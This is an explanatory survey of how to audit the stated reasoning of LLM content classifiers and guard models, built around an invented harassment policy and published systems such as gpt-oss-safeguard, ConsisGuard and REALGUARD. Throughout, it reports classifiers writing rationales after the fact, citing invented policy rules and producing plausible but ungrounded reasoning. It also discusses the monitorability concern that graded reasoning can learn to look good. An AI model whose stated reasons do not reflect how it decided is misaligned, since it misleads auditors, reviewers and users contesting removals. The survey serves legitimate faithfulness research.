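# Auditing the stated reasoning of LLM content classifiers

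## What a content classifier states and what an audit can check

A content classifier is a system that assigns a label to a text, an image or a conversation under a written policy. Platforms use classifiers to decide which posts break their rules on harassment, hate speech or self-harm. AI companies use them as *guard models*, which screen the prompts or responses of another AI system. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms traditionally built classifiers. Experts labelled example posts according to the policy's guidelines, and engineers trained a model on those labels, so the model learned the policy only through the examples. A large language model (LLM) can take the policy itself as part of its input, so a platform can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the model.

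An LLM can also state intermediate findings along with its label, such as whom a post targets or whether an exception applies. These statements look like the reasons for the decision, and auditors would like to use them that way. Doing so takes some care because four questions are easy to confuse: whether the statements are true of the post, whether they apply the policy correctly, whether the label follows from them, and whether they played any part in how the model arrived at the label.

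### From content to label

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the setup they use at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. The prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The model assigns a probability to each possible label, and the system outputs "violation" when the probability of a violation reaches a threshold, which the engineers calibrate on a separate validation set. Their sample prompt presents the policy as a series of steps. The model must think step by step and then return a short structured answer, with a true/false or yes/no key for each policy step and another key for the conclusion.

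The values under the policy-step keys are *findings*, stated intermediate judgments that someone can check one by one. The thinking before them is a *rationale*, free-form text that the model offers as the reason for its label. The *label* is the final output. A *decision rule* is an explicit function from findings to a label, and the sample prompt does not state one. The model writes the value under the conclusion key the same way it writes the others, so the format allows it to answer "false" at every step and "true" at the end.

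Let x be the content, f the findings and y the label. The chain x → f → y, with y = g(f) where a decision rule g exists, assumes that the content affects the label only through the findings. An LLM can violate this assumption because x is still part of its input when it generates y, so y can depend on x directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same chain for reasoning models in general, from prompt to stated reasoning to answer. It treats the stated reasoning as an after-the-fact rationalisation if the model computes the answer directly from the prompt, however well the reasoning and answer match.

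### A harassment policy with three findings

A small invented policy will do for the rest of the argument. It has three findings:

- A: the post targets an identifiable private person.
- B: the post demeans or threatens that person.
- C: the post quotes the abuse in order to report or condemn it.

The label is "violation" exactly when A and B hold and C does not. Only one of the eight possible combinations of these three yes/no findings gives that label.

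The first example, the abusive post, reads: "Dana Whitlock from the Mill Road bakery is a worthless thief. Someone should make her sorry." The second, the reporting post, reads: "A stranger put this up about my sister: 'Dana Whitlock from the Mill Road bakery is a worthless thief. Someone should make her sorry.' Please report the account." The correct findings for the abusive post are yes for A and B and no for C, which gives "violation". For the reporting post, all three are yes, which gives "no violation".

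This already assumes one reading of the policy, in which A and B cover any words in the post, including quoted ones. A platform could equally decide that quoting an insult does not demean anybody. B would then be false for the reporting post, and C would be unnecessary. Either reading is workable, but an auditor who does not know which one the platform chose cannot tell a wrong finding from one that is correct under the other reading.

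C is also the hardest of the three to get right. It depends on the distinction between using words and mentioning them, which Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* on pairs of harmful statements and replies that rebut them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked separately whether a text was itself hateful or misinformative, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose use or mention it had got wrong, compared with 4.5% of those it had got right. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are out of date. The link between the two errors is a correlation across separate prompts, and some replies may be harder on both tasks, but it is what one would expect if a classifier's mistakes about a finding like C carried through to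 its labels.

### Four properties that come apart

*Grounding* means that a finding is true of the content and applies the policy correctly. Suppose a classifier returns Output 1 for the reporting post: A yes, B yes, C no, and "violation". The finding on C is false because the post asks people to report the account. Grounding can also fail when the model has every fact right. If Dana Whitlock sat on the city council and the policy counted councillors as public figures, a classifier could describe her job accurately and still be wrong to answer yes to A.

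Checking grounding requires a person or system that can read both the post and the policy. Liu and colleagues note that a compiler gives deterministic feedback on code and that software can often check the intermediate steps in mathematics, but they write that content moderation has no comparable "safety compiler".

*Entailment* means that the label follows from the stated findings under the policy. Output 2, also about the reporting post, gives A yes, B yes, C yes, and "violation". All three findings are correct, but the label contradicts them. The rationale might be that repeating abuse spreads it, whatever the purpose, which is a reasonable view of harassment but not what this policy says. A few lines of code can detect the failure from the findings and the rule, without the post or the model.

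Stated reasoning has *causal faithfulness* if it produced the label, so that changing the reasoning would change the label. Output 3, for the abusive post, gives A yes, B yes, C no, and "violation". Every value is right and the label follows from them. But suppose this classifier labels any post containing the word "worthless" a violation and then generates findings to fit. If a tester changed C to yes and let the model continue, the label would still be "violation". An auditor couldn't detect this from Output 3 alone, but it would cause errors on other posts, such as the reporting post, which contains the same word.

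Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this property into parts. Each stated step should make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps and not on some ulterior factor, and the steps should leave out no critical cause. They also ask for soundness, meaning correct reasoning by the standards of the field, while conceding that a model can reason badly and report it accurately. (In the vocabulary here, soundness belongs under grounding and entailment.)

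Their informal test for an irrelevant step is to replace it with its negation and see whether the answer stays the same. That test needs adjusting when there is a decision rule. For the abusive post, negating any one finding should change the label. For the reporting post, only negating C should change it. For a post where A and B are both false, no single negation should change the label, so a classifier that keeps its label is behaving as the rule requires.

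*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. Output 4 has the same findings and label as Output 3, and comes from a classifier whose label depends on its findings. Its rationale is "Name, insult, no quote, so yes." Nothing in it is wrong, but most people would want more than that before removing a post.

| Output | Post | A, B, C | Label | Grounding | Entailment | Causal faithfulness | Plausibility |
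|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reporting | yes, yes, no | violation | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| 2 | reporting | yes, yes, yes | violation | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| 3 | abusive | yes, yes, no | violation | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| 4 | abusive | yes, yes, no | violation | holds | holds | holds | fails |

No reader could fill in the causal column from the outputs themselves. It rests on what the examples stipulate about each classifier.

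A label can be correct even when some of the findings behind it are false. For the reporting post, a classifier might return A no, B yes, C no, and "no violation". The label is right and follows from the findings, but two of the findings are false. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in mathematics, in which a model works out a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. *FACT-E* (2026), a method for scoring chains of reasoning, starts from the observation that flawed or hallucinated steps can often lead to a correct answer.

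So high accuracy does not show that a classifier's stated reasoning is faithful. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested twelve open models on seven tasks, from code generation to legal decisions. They counted an output as faithful only if its reasoning and answer took a consistent stance and inserting contrary reasoning had an effect. They found that 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because of inconsistent stances. After they controlled for model and task, accuracy had no statistically significant association with faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which uses a different measure, also reports no consistently clear association between the two. Neither work covers content moderation, so the 49.7% figure can't be assumed to apply to moderation classifiers. The lack of a dependable link between accuracy and faithfulness seems more likely to carry over, because cases like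 the one above are easy to construct.

### Plausibility against faithfulness

Human readers notice an explanation's plausibility before its other properties, and can easily mistake it for them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility should be kept strictly separate from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They reason that people cannot judge faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead.

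If people make better decisions with the explanation than without it, that also doesn't show that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their performance would improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

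Plausibility and faithfulness can be measured separately. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked LLMs to pick out the input words behind a classification. They call these words the rationale, which is narrower than the free text meant here. They compared the words with those human annotators had marked, roughly a test of plausibility, and masked them to see whether the prediction changed, a test of faithfulness. Words that the models named when prompted were less faithful than words the researchers identified from the models' internal attention and gradients. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the design still illustrates why one score cannot replace the other.

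Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on worked examples and then rewarded it for correct labels. This training led it to write well-structured rationales that supported the expected label but often weren't grounded in the policy. An auditor skimming them would have missed the problem.

There is some evidence that convincing rationales sway people. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that people labelling data agreed more with an LLM's labels when they saw its explanations. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 participants report illegal posts in a simulated feed. Some got a single suggested legal provision with a short rationale, some got arguments for and against several provisions, and some got no help. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who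 saw the single suggestion. The single suggestion also did not improve the reasons people wrote in their own reports, and could make them worse than unaided ones. The participants represented ordinary users, so trained reviewers may well do better. But a platform that measures its classifier by how often reviewers agree after reading the rationale is partly measuring how persuasive the rationale is.

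Explanations can still provide evidence of error. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had the model DeepSeek-R1 classify film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries, and used simple word-based classifiers to identify which words in each text supported or contradicted the chosen label. Explanations for wrong labels mentioned considerably more of the contradicting words than explanations for correct ones. An auditor could use this signal to choose which decisions to inspect. However, the method compares the explanation with outside evidence and, as Patil states, does not probe the model's internal decision process.

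### Who reads the audit record

An *audit record* stores the policy version, content, findings, evidence, rule and label so that someone can check the decision later. The evidence may be, for example, the words in the post that support each finding. Several kinds of people may open the record, and they need different things from it.

A policy team wants to know whether its text has the intended effect across many posts. If the label "violation" suddenly becomes more common, the team needs counts for each finding to see whether more posts are threatening people or an edit to the policy has changed how the model answers C. The team also needs the exact prompt, since small changes in wording can change the labels. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same moderation policies and tested them on requests for music playlists. A version with altered punctuation and a more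 concise version were almost equally accurate (78.90% and 78.97%) but labelled some requests differently. The researchers recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a log of each change to the prompt and the reason for it, alongside records of inputs, the policy components involved and outputs. They add that such a log does not show how the model processes the prompt internally.

A list of findings, each with the words that support it, is most helpful to an appeals reviewer, who is judging a single post and can go straight to the disputed finding. If the sister's reporting post comes back on appeal with Output 1, the reviewer needs to see "C: no" next to the full post. A paragraph about the harm of calling someone worthless would be true, but it would draw the reviewer's attention away from the mistake.

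An outside auditor has less reason to trust the platform's account, so checking grounding requires a sample of posts chosen independently of the platform, including posts the classifier left up, and the policy in force at the time. To check entailment, the auditor needs only the rule and the stored values. Stored records are not enough to check causal faithfulness. The auditor needs to rerun the classifier with altered findings or confirm from the system's design that the label could only have come from the findings.

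The user whose post disappears normally never sees the audit record, but in the European Union that person has a right to some of what it contains. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the official text from the Council of the EU, applies when a hosting provider removes or demotes content, restricts payments, or suspends a service or account because the content is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. The provider must then give the affected user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". (The duty applies only where the provider has the user's contact details, and it does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content.) Among other things the statement must contain:

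- the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision;
- where applicable, information on the use of automated means;
- the legal or contractual ground, with an explanation of why the content falls foul of it;
- the possibilities for redress.

It must also be precise enough, as far as is reasonably possible, to let the user make effective use of that redress.

Separate findings would help the sister with that last requirement. A statement that her post named and demeaned a private person gives her little to contest, because both points are true under this policy. Adding the finding that "the post does not quote the abuse in order to report it" shows her exactly what to dispute.

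The phrase "relied on" raises a harder problem because, read literally, it requires the provider to state the facts that actually led to the decision, which is close to requiring causal faithfulness. A provider's statement based on Output 3 would list true facts and cite the right clause, but the decision would have relied on none of them. Article 17 gives no test for whether a decision relied on the stated facts, and the provider could not tell from the stored findings, because Outputs 3 and 4 have identical findings and labels.

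## Classifiers that report their own reasoning

The simplest way to get findings from an LLM classifier is to ask for them. In a *self-report* design, the model writes the findings or rationale and also chooses the label, and nothing outside the model makes the two agree. Several guard models work this way, but they differ in when they write the explanation and what their developers trained it to match. Both choices affect what an auditor can learn from the explanation.

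### Policy and content in, reasoning and label out

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. Each model takes a policy and some content, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The developer supplies the policy, which might cover posts about cheating on a gaming forum or fake reviews on a review site.

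Suppose a platform gives the model the harassment policy and the reporting post. The model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. It starts with a *chain of thought*, working text that comes before the answer. This might note that the post names Dana Whitlock, that it contains an insult and a threat, and that the poster is quoting a stranger in order to report him. Then the model writes the label. If r is the reasoning, x the content and y the label, the probability of the whole output is

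p(r, y | policy, x) = p(r | policy, x) · p(y | policy, x, r).

The second factor governs the choice of label given the reasoning r, the policy and the post. Only training determines how much each of these affects the label. A developer can influence the reasoning through the wording of the policy, but that doesn't ensure that the label follows from the reasoning.

OpenAI tells developers that they can review the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. That is a claim about causal faithfulness, and the accuracy results that OpenAI published with the release don't test it. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the labels for all of them matched the reference labels. By this strict standard the larger model scored 46.3%, ahead of gpt-5-thinking at 43.2% and the base model, gpt-oss-120b, at 32.5%.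 On OpenAI's public moderation benchmark from 2022 it reached an F1 of 82.9%. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are really harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags.)

The training that OpenAI describes also focuses on the label. gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of an approach developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment. It may have, since good reasoning often helps a model get the label right. But a correct label earns the same reward even when the reasoning is irrelevant. The same kind of reward left the Meta classifier discussed earlier with tidy but often ungrounded rationales.

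### Reasoning that nobody graded

In *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI warns that the models' chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that reflects neither OpenAI's standard policies nor the policy the developer supplied. OpenAI attributes this to not directly rewarding or penalising the content of the chains of thought during training.

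For the reporting post, such a chain of thought might include a rule that users must black out names when they quote abuse, and then conclude "violation", even though the harassment policy has no rule about names. The model may have applied this invented rule, in which case other posts that quote abuse are being removed for the same reason. Or it may have reached "violation" because of the insult, and the invented rule made no difference. The policy team would need to respond differently in the two cases, but the stored text doesn't show which one occurred. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens. The hallucination tests in the same report use factual questions and don't check whether the models' reasoning describes a policy correctly.

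OpenAI left the reasoning ungraded, citing a position paper it had joined with other laboratories. The paper urges developers to consider how their decisions affect the "monitorability" of chains of thought, which is roughly whether people can spot problems by reading them. If a developer penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good while reaching its answers the same way as before. Ungraded reasoning avoids that particular distortion, so it is somewhat better evidence about the model than graded reasoning would be, but it is less suitable to show anyone. A platform that copied it into a statement of reasons for a user could end up citing a rule that doesn't exist.

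gpt-oss-safeguard takes a lot of time and computing power, and OpenAI says that internally it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner assesses. If a platform copies this arrangement, any abusive post that the first classifier misses will have no chain of thought to inspect.

### Rationales written from known labels

Other developers train the reasoning directly. This requires examples of good rationales, but most moderation datasets contain only texts and labels. The usual solution is *distillation*, in which a large "teacher" model writes the missing rationales and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them.

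GuardReasoner, a guard model from 2025, writes a rationale before labelling whether a user's request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the assistant's response is harmful. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GuardReasoner's training set has 127,544 examples containing 460,659 written reasoning steps. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was the teacher model.

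In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, to give its label before explaining it. They used two-round conversations in which the model first gives its label and any categories of harm, then writes a "critique" explaining them. The critique can't have produced the label, because the model has already given the label when it starts writing the critique. Wen and colleagues present this order as an advantage, since users who want only the label can skip the critique and save time.

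Training on critiques still seems to have improved the labels. ThinkGuard's F1 averaged 74.8% across four benchmarks, compared with 72.3% for a version that Wen and colleagues trained on labels alone. However, the label-only version did slightly better on BeaverTails, which supplied the training examples (83.7% against 82.3%). Learning to explain decisions may therefore have changed how the model makes them. But for any single post, the model gives the label first and then writes a critique defending it.

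For their training data, Wen and colleagues gave the teachers, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, the correct label for each example and asked for a critique that explained it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, use known labels too, but train their student to write the rationale before the label. They express the teacher's task as

Rᵢ = f_T(C, Xᵢ, Yᵢ*),

where C is the policy (not finding C of the harassment policy), Xᵢ is the text, Yᵢ* is the correct label and Rᵢ is the rationale that the teacher f_T writes. The prompt template that they print for the teacher has places for the risk categories and the user's request but none for the label, so it isn't clear how the teacher receives it.

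If the teacher had to work out the label itself, it would sometimes get it wrong, and the student would learn from a rationale for the wrong conclusion. Giving the teacher the label avoids this, but the teacher then defends a verdict instead of judging the text. If a human annotator has mislabelled the reporting post as a violation, a capable teacher can write a convincing rationale for that too: the post names a private person, repeats a threat against her and spreads the abuse to new readers. The student then learns a mistake about the reporting exception from a rationale that looks carefully reasoned.

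The student also learns something about how reasons relate to labels. Its training minimises

−log p(R, Y* | C, X) = −log p(R | C, X) − log p(Y* | C, X, R).

The last term rewards the student for predicting the correct label after reading the rationale. The student can do this by following the rationale, as an auditor would hope, or by recognising the kind of post and ignoring the rationale. If the teacher works as intended, every rationale in the training set supports its label, so both strategies give the same answer and the term rewards them equally. They give different answers only when the rationale supports one label and the post resembles examples with the opposite label, and this training set has few or no such cases.

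The term for the rationale raises a different problem. The teacher already had the verdict when it began writing, so its rationales can lean towards that verdict from the start. To imitate them, the student has to predict early which verdict to support. It may therefore settle on a label from the post and then write a rationale to support it. Work on LeanGuard, another guard model, offers evidence that the label can precede the reasoning. Islam and colleagues similarly object that writing rationales for known labels encourages reasoning in support of a predetermined decision, and that a model trained this way never has to explore the other interpretation of a prompt.

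### When the label contradicts the rationale

Even after this kind of training, a model can write a rationale for one label and output the other. Wang and colleagues name two forms of this mismatch. In *under-enforcement*, the model describes a harm in its rationale but labels the content "safe". For example, it might write that the abusive post insults and threatens a private person, then label the post "safe". In *over-enforcement*, the model writes that the content is acceptable but labels it "unsafe", as in Output 2 for the reporting post.

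In both cases, the classifier's verdict doesn't follow from its stated reasoning, but the errors harm different people. Under-enforcement leaves Dana Whitlock exposed to a threat that the classifier detected, while over-enforcement removes the sister's post even though the classifier's reasoning implies that it is allowed.

To measure such failures, Wang and colleagues have a language model act as judge and give two scores:

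- policy grounding, S_pg = J_pg(C, X, R), for how correctly the rationale applies the policy to the text;
- decision entailment, S_de = J_de(R, Y), for how well the label follows from the rationale.

The overall consistency score is a weighted average, S_pec = λS_pg + (1 − λ)S_de, so it doesn't show which part failed. A well-grounded rationale with a label that contradicts it might score 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment, while a badly mistaken rationale with a label that follows from it might score 2 and 10. With λ at one half, both would score 6 overall.

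The two scores are also less separate in practice than in their formulas. The judge's prompt for decision entailment includes the moderated content and has the judge deduct two points for each type of harm the rationale missed. A label can follow from a rationale that missed a harm, so part of this entailment score measures grounding. Neither score measures causal faithfulness, because the judge reads only finished text.

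Wang and colleagues built the guard model ConsisGuard to reduce the mismatch, and trained it in two stages. In the first, Policy-to-Decision Trajectory Distillation, DeepSeek-R1 writes rationales from known labels, and the student model is trained only on those whose consistency score passes a threshold. This filter might catch the mislabelled reporting post if the judge detects that the rationale misapplies the exception. The entailment score alone probably would not, because the rationale does support the wrong label.

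The second stage, Functional Coupling Alignment, works on the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues use causal tracing, a method for locating the components that affect a particular output, to find one set of attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information between words) involved in writing the rationale and another involved in choosing the label. They summarise the activity of the two sets as vectors v_R and v_Y. They then train the model to keep these vectors, and the difference between them, close to reference values v_R* and v_Y* taken from examples with high consistency:

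L_fc = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖².

The third term is meant to preserve the link between reasoning and decision, but it is zero whenever the first two are both zero. The reference values come from other examples and stay fixed during training, so matching them doesn't show that a different rationale would have changed the label of a given post. None of the reported comparisons tests this by editing a rationale.

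The main results for the 7-billion-parameter model are below, with F1 averaged over five benchmarks of harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues report consistency in two comparisons, one of the training stages and one of alternative training methods.

| Model | Average prompt F1 | Consistency (stages) | Consistency (methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before this training | 69.94 | 8.02 | 8.39 |
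| Second stage only | 75.90 | 9.13 | – |
| First stage only | 81.10 | 9.11 | – |
| Both stages (ConsisGuard) | 81.58 | 9.39 | 9.36 |
| DPO | 80.69 | – | 9.65 |

The rise in F1 from 69.94 to 81.58 is large, but the baseline is a general-purpose model without this training. GuardReasoner's 8B model scores 80.82 on the same benchmarks, less than a point lower. Most of the gain comes from the first stage, and the second adds about half a point.

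Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard method that trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. It scores higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1. Wang and colleagues respond that preference training can improve "surface-level consistency" while doing less for the model's internal coupling. They may be right, but their explanation implies that their consistency score can reward surface agreement.

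There are other reasons not to rely heavily on these scores. The untrained base model has the same F1 in both comparisons, but its consistency score is 8.02 in one and 8.39 in the other, a larger difference than the gap between DPO and ConsisGuard. Wang and colleagues also used the consistency score to select the training examples, so the trained model will probably write rationales that the judge rates highly. They acknowledge that the scores may inherit the judge's biases and that human validation would strengthen them.

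One of their smaller experiments is more informative about grounding and entailment. F1 fell to 79.90 when they removed policy grounding from the filter, but only to 80.88 when they removed decision entailment. If the difference is real, getting the policy right in the training rationales matters more for accuracy than making the label follow from them.

ConsisGuard makes contradictions between the model's reasoning and its label less common but doesn't rule them out. The model writes its reasoning and then "harmful" or "unharmful", and the output format still allows either label after any reasoning.

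### Explanations written only for an audit

Writing a rationale for every decision is slow, and few of those rationales will ever be read. In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, GuardReasoner's 8B model produced about 269 tokens of reasoning and took 792 milliseconds per item. Their own guard model, REALGUARD, therefore separates the decision from the explanation.

REALGUARD reasons in *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally before it produces a word. It feeds each hidden state back in as the next input, without turning it into text. REALGUARD starts from GuardReasoner and replaces its written rationales with hidden states, one of its three judgments at a time. The finished model takes at most six of these internal steps before it writes its labels. The 8B version needs fewer than two on average and takes about 57 milliseconds, with slightly better overall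 accuracy than GuardReasoner.

No one can read hidden states directly, so when someone requests an explanation, a second, smaller model called the audit decoder writes one from the original text and the hidden states. The decoder is trained on shortened versions of the rationales in GuardReasoner's training set. This training never alters the guard model, so the explanation has no influence on the label. The decoder learns to reproduce a teacher's rationales for similar cases, which does not establish that its explanations match what the hidden states did.

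Liu, Li and colleagues use another language model to test the explanations in two ways. For *label recovery*, the model predicts the label from the explanation, with the original text available. For *acceptability*, it judges whether the explanation is broadly consistent with the text and gives enough support for a judgment. People who checked 386 explanations by the same criteria agreed with the model about 95% of the time.

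The most useful result comes from training decoders with some of the input missing:

| What the decoder receives | Label recovery (F1) | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Text and hidden states (8B guard model) | 83.86 | 87.73% |
| Hidden states only (8B guard model) | 82.07 | 58.95% |
| Text only | 82.25 | 83.75% |

The text-only decoder is a separate model with no access to the guard model's reasoning, yet its explanations are acceptable almost as often as those of the full version. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that the hidden states improve both measures, but the gains are about 1.6 points on label recovery and 4 on acceptability. Most of what makes these explanations acceptable comes from reading the text, which any competent model could do for an auditor. The decoder with only hidden states can often convey the label, but it is much worse at giving acceptable grounds for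 it.

Label recovery is also a doubtful measure of whether an explanation reflects the guard model's decision. The researchers compare the recovered label with a "reference" label. If that is the benchmark's correct label, as the term suggests, an explanation that accurately describes a wrong decision would lower the score.

Liu, Li and colleagues include a failure case in which a user asks, "Is digoxen fatal?", apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin, and the assistant replies that it is not. An overdose of digoxin can kill, but REALGUARD labels the reply unharmful, and the audit decoder explains that it "provides factual information without any negative implications". The explanation is fluent and agrees with the label, but it is wrong for the same reason. A reviewer who relied on it would be less likely to catch the error than one who had only the conversation. The researchers caution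 that the explanations' usefulness for review does not establish that they are causally faithful.

### Evidence phrases

Islam and colleagues propose ARBITER, a guard model that adds a kind of explanation that is easier to test. Before labelling a prompt, it writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, a short argument that it is unsafe, and a "deliberation" that weighs the two. The base model that later becomes the guard generates the training examples. It writes all three parts without seeing the correct label, so they are not written to justify a known answer.

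In each training example, Islam and colleagues follow the deliberation with a line naming the winning argument, and they take the winner from the dataset's correct label. If the deliberation favoured the wrong side, the model trains on reasoning followed by the opposite verdict. They add a training term that pushes the deliberation towards the correct side, but some mismatch remains. Two annotators read 200 of the trained model's outputs, and each found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. The line naming the winner agreed with the label in 99.5%. Some of the deliberations that didn't agree may have stopped before picking a side, since each has a limit of 40 tokens.

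ARBITER makes the opposite trade-off from ConsisGuard. ConsisGuard's teacher is given the labels and produces rationales that agree with them, so the agreement is little evidence of how anyone would have judged the text without them. ARBITER's base model has to judge the text without being given the answer, and its reasoning sometimes visibly fails to support the label. An auditor may prefer this because a visible contradiction at least identifies a decision worth checking.

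ARBITER's final output contains the label and, for unsafe prompts, a list of words copied from the prompt as evidence. For the abusive post, the list might be "worthless thief" and "make her sorry". The model learns to choose these phrases by training on datasets with the unsafe words marked. Anyone can check that a quoted phrase appears in the post, but they can't check a sentence about the poster's intent this way.

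Islam and colleagues test the phrases by deleting them from the prompt and running the model again. If pᵢ⁰ is the probability of "unsafe" for the original prompt i and pᵢᶜ is the probability after deletion c, the average drop over N prompts is

Comp(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ⁰ − pᵢᶜ).

The average probability of "unsafe" started at 0.99 in every setting. Deleting all the cited phrases reduced it to 0.19 for the version trained and tested on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, but only to 0.56 for the version trained and tested on the WildGuardMix dataset. On average, the WildGuardMix version still leaned towards "unsafe" without any of the evidence it had cited.

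These drops connect the explanation to something the label depends on, unlike the judge's scores for ConsisGuard and the acceptability ratings for REALGUARD. But the test changes only the post, not the stated reasoning, so it shows that the cited words affect the label without showing that citing them does. ARBITER writes the list after the label anyway. Removing a threat also makes a post less threatening, so any competent classifier should become less confident, whatever explanation it gave. Islam and colleagues report no comparison with deleting other words of similar length, which would help to separate the two effects.

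The test also covers only unsafe prompts that the model flagged correctly. When ARBITER labels a prompt safe, its explanation is always the fixed phrase "safe prompt", so an auditor has nothing to examine when harmful content gets through. If it wrongly flagged the reporting post, it would probably cite the same phrases as for the abusive post, and deleting them would probably lower the probability of "unsafe" there too. The explanation would omit "Please report the account", the words that show the mistake, because it lists only evidence for "unsafe".

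## Testing whether the stated reasoning produced the label

ARBITER's deletion test changes the post, so it can't isolate what the explanation contributes to the label. A more direct test keeps the post fixed, alters the stated reasoning and lets the model continue from there. If r is the original reasoning and r′ the altered version, the tester compares

p(y | policy, x, r) with p(y | policy, x, r′).

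Changing C to yes for the abusive post should make the classifier behind Output 4 switch to "no violation", but it would not switch the one behind Output 3.

If the label changes, the reasoning text can affect it. But in the original run, the reasoning and the post itself may each have been enough to produce "violation". If the label stays the same, it may not depend on the reasoning, or the model may have corrected the error the tester introduced. For example, if the tester changes C to no for the reporting post, a good classifier might still answer "no violation" because the post says "Please report the account". That protects the sister's post, but the label no longer depends on the finding in the audit record.

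### Replacing the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports two versions of this test on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. For each model and task, the researchers used 50 questions the model had answered correctly. In one version, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it.

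They also tested whether the answer was readable from the model's hidden states before it wrote any reasoning, using a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. They recorded the activity at the last token before the reasoning and averaged it separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction, w = μ_yes − μ_no, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activity points in that direction. The probe's AUC is the probability that it scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

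The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On anachronisms, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning, and removing the reasoning made little difference. But false reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. A model can therefore lean toward an answer early and still be influenced by the reasoning that follows on the same task. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can still overturn them.

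Judging whether an action is acceptable is the closest of the four tasks to content moderation, and it gives an auditor the least reason to believe that the stated reasoning produced the answer. The answer could be read in advance, removing the reasoning changed almost nothing, and in four of the five models false reasoning changed fewer than one answer in five.

To test whether the direction w affects answers or merely predicts them, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the model's activity while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions. In some of the flipped cases, the model made up a fact to support the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. An audit record like this would fail on grounding. In others, the model stated correct premises and then contradicted them, which would fail on entailment.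 However, the researchers were still adding w when the model wrote the answer itself, so part of the effect may have been on the choice of the final word.

These models had not had the reinforcement learning that teaches newer "reasoning models" to work through a problem before answering. An appendix repeats the probing and steering on one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, from the same family as the base model of gpt-oss-safeguard. The probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning. That would make gpt-oss-safeguard's stated reasoning more useful to an auditor, but the hypothesis rests on a failed intervention on one model, and none of the tasks involved applying a written policy.

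### LeanGuard and the case against reasoning

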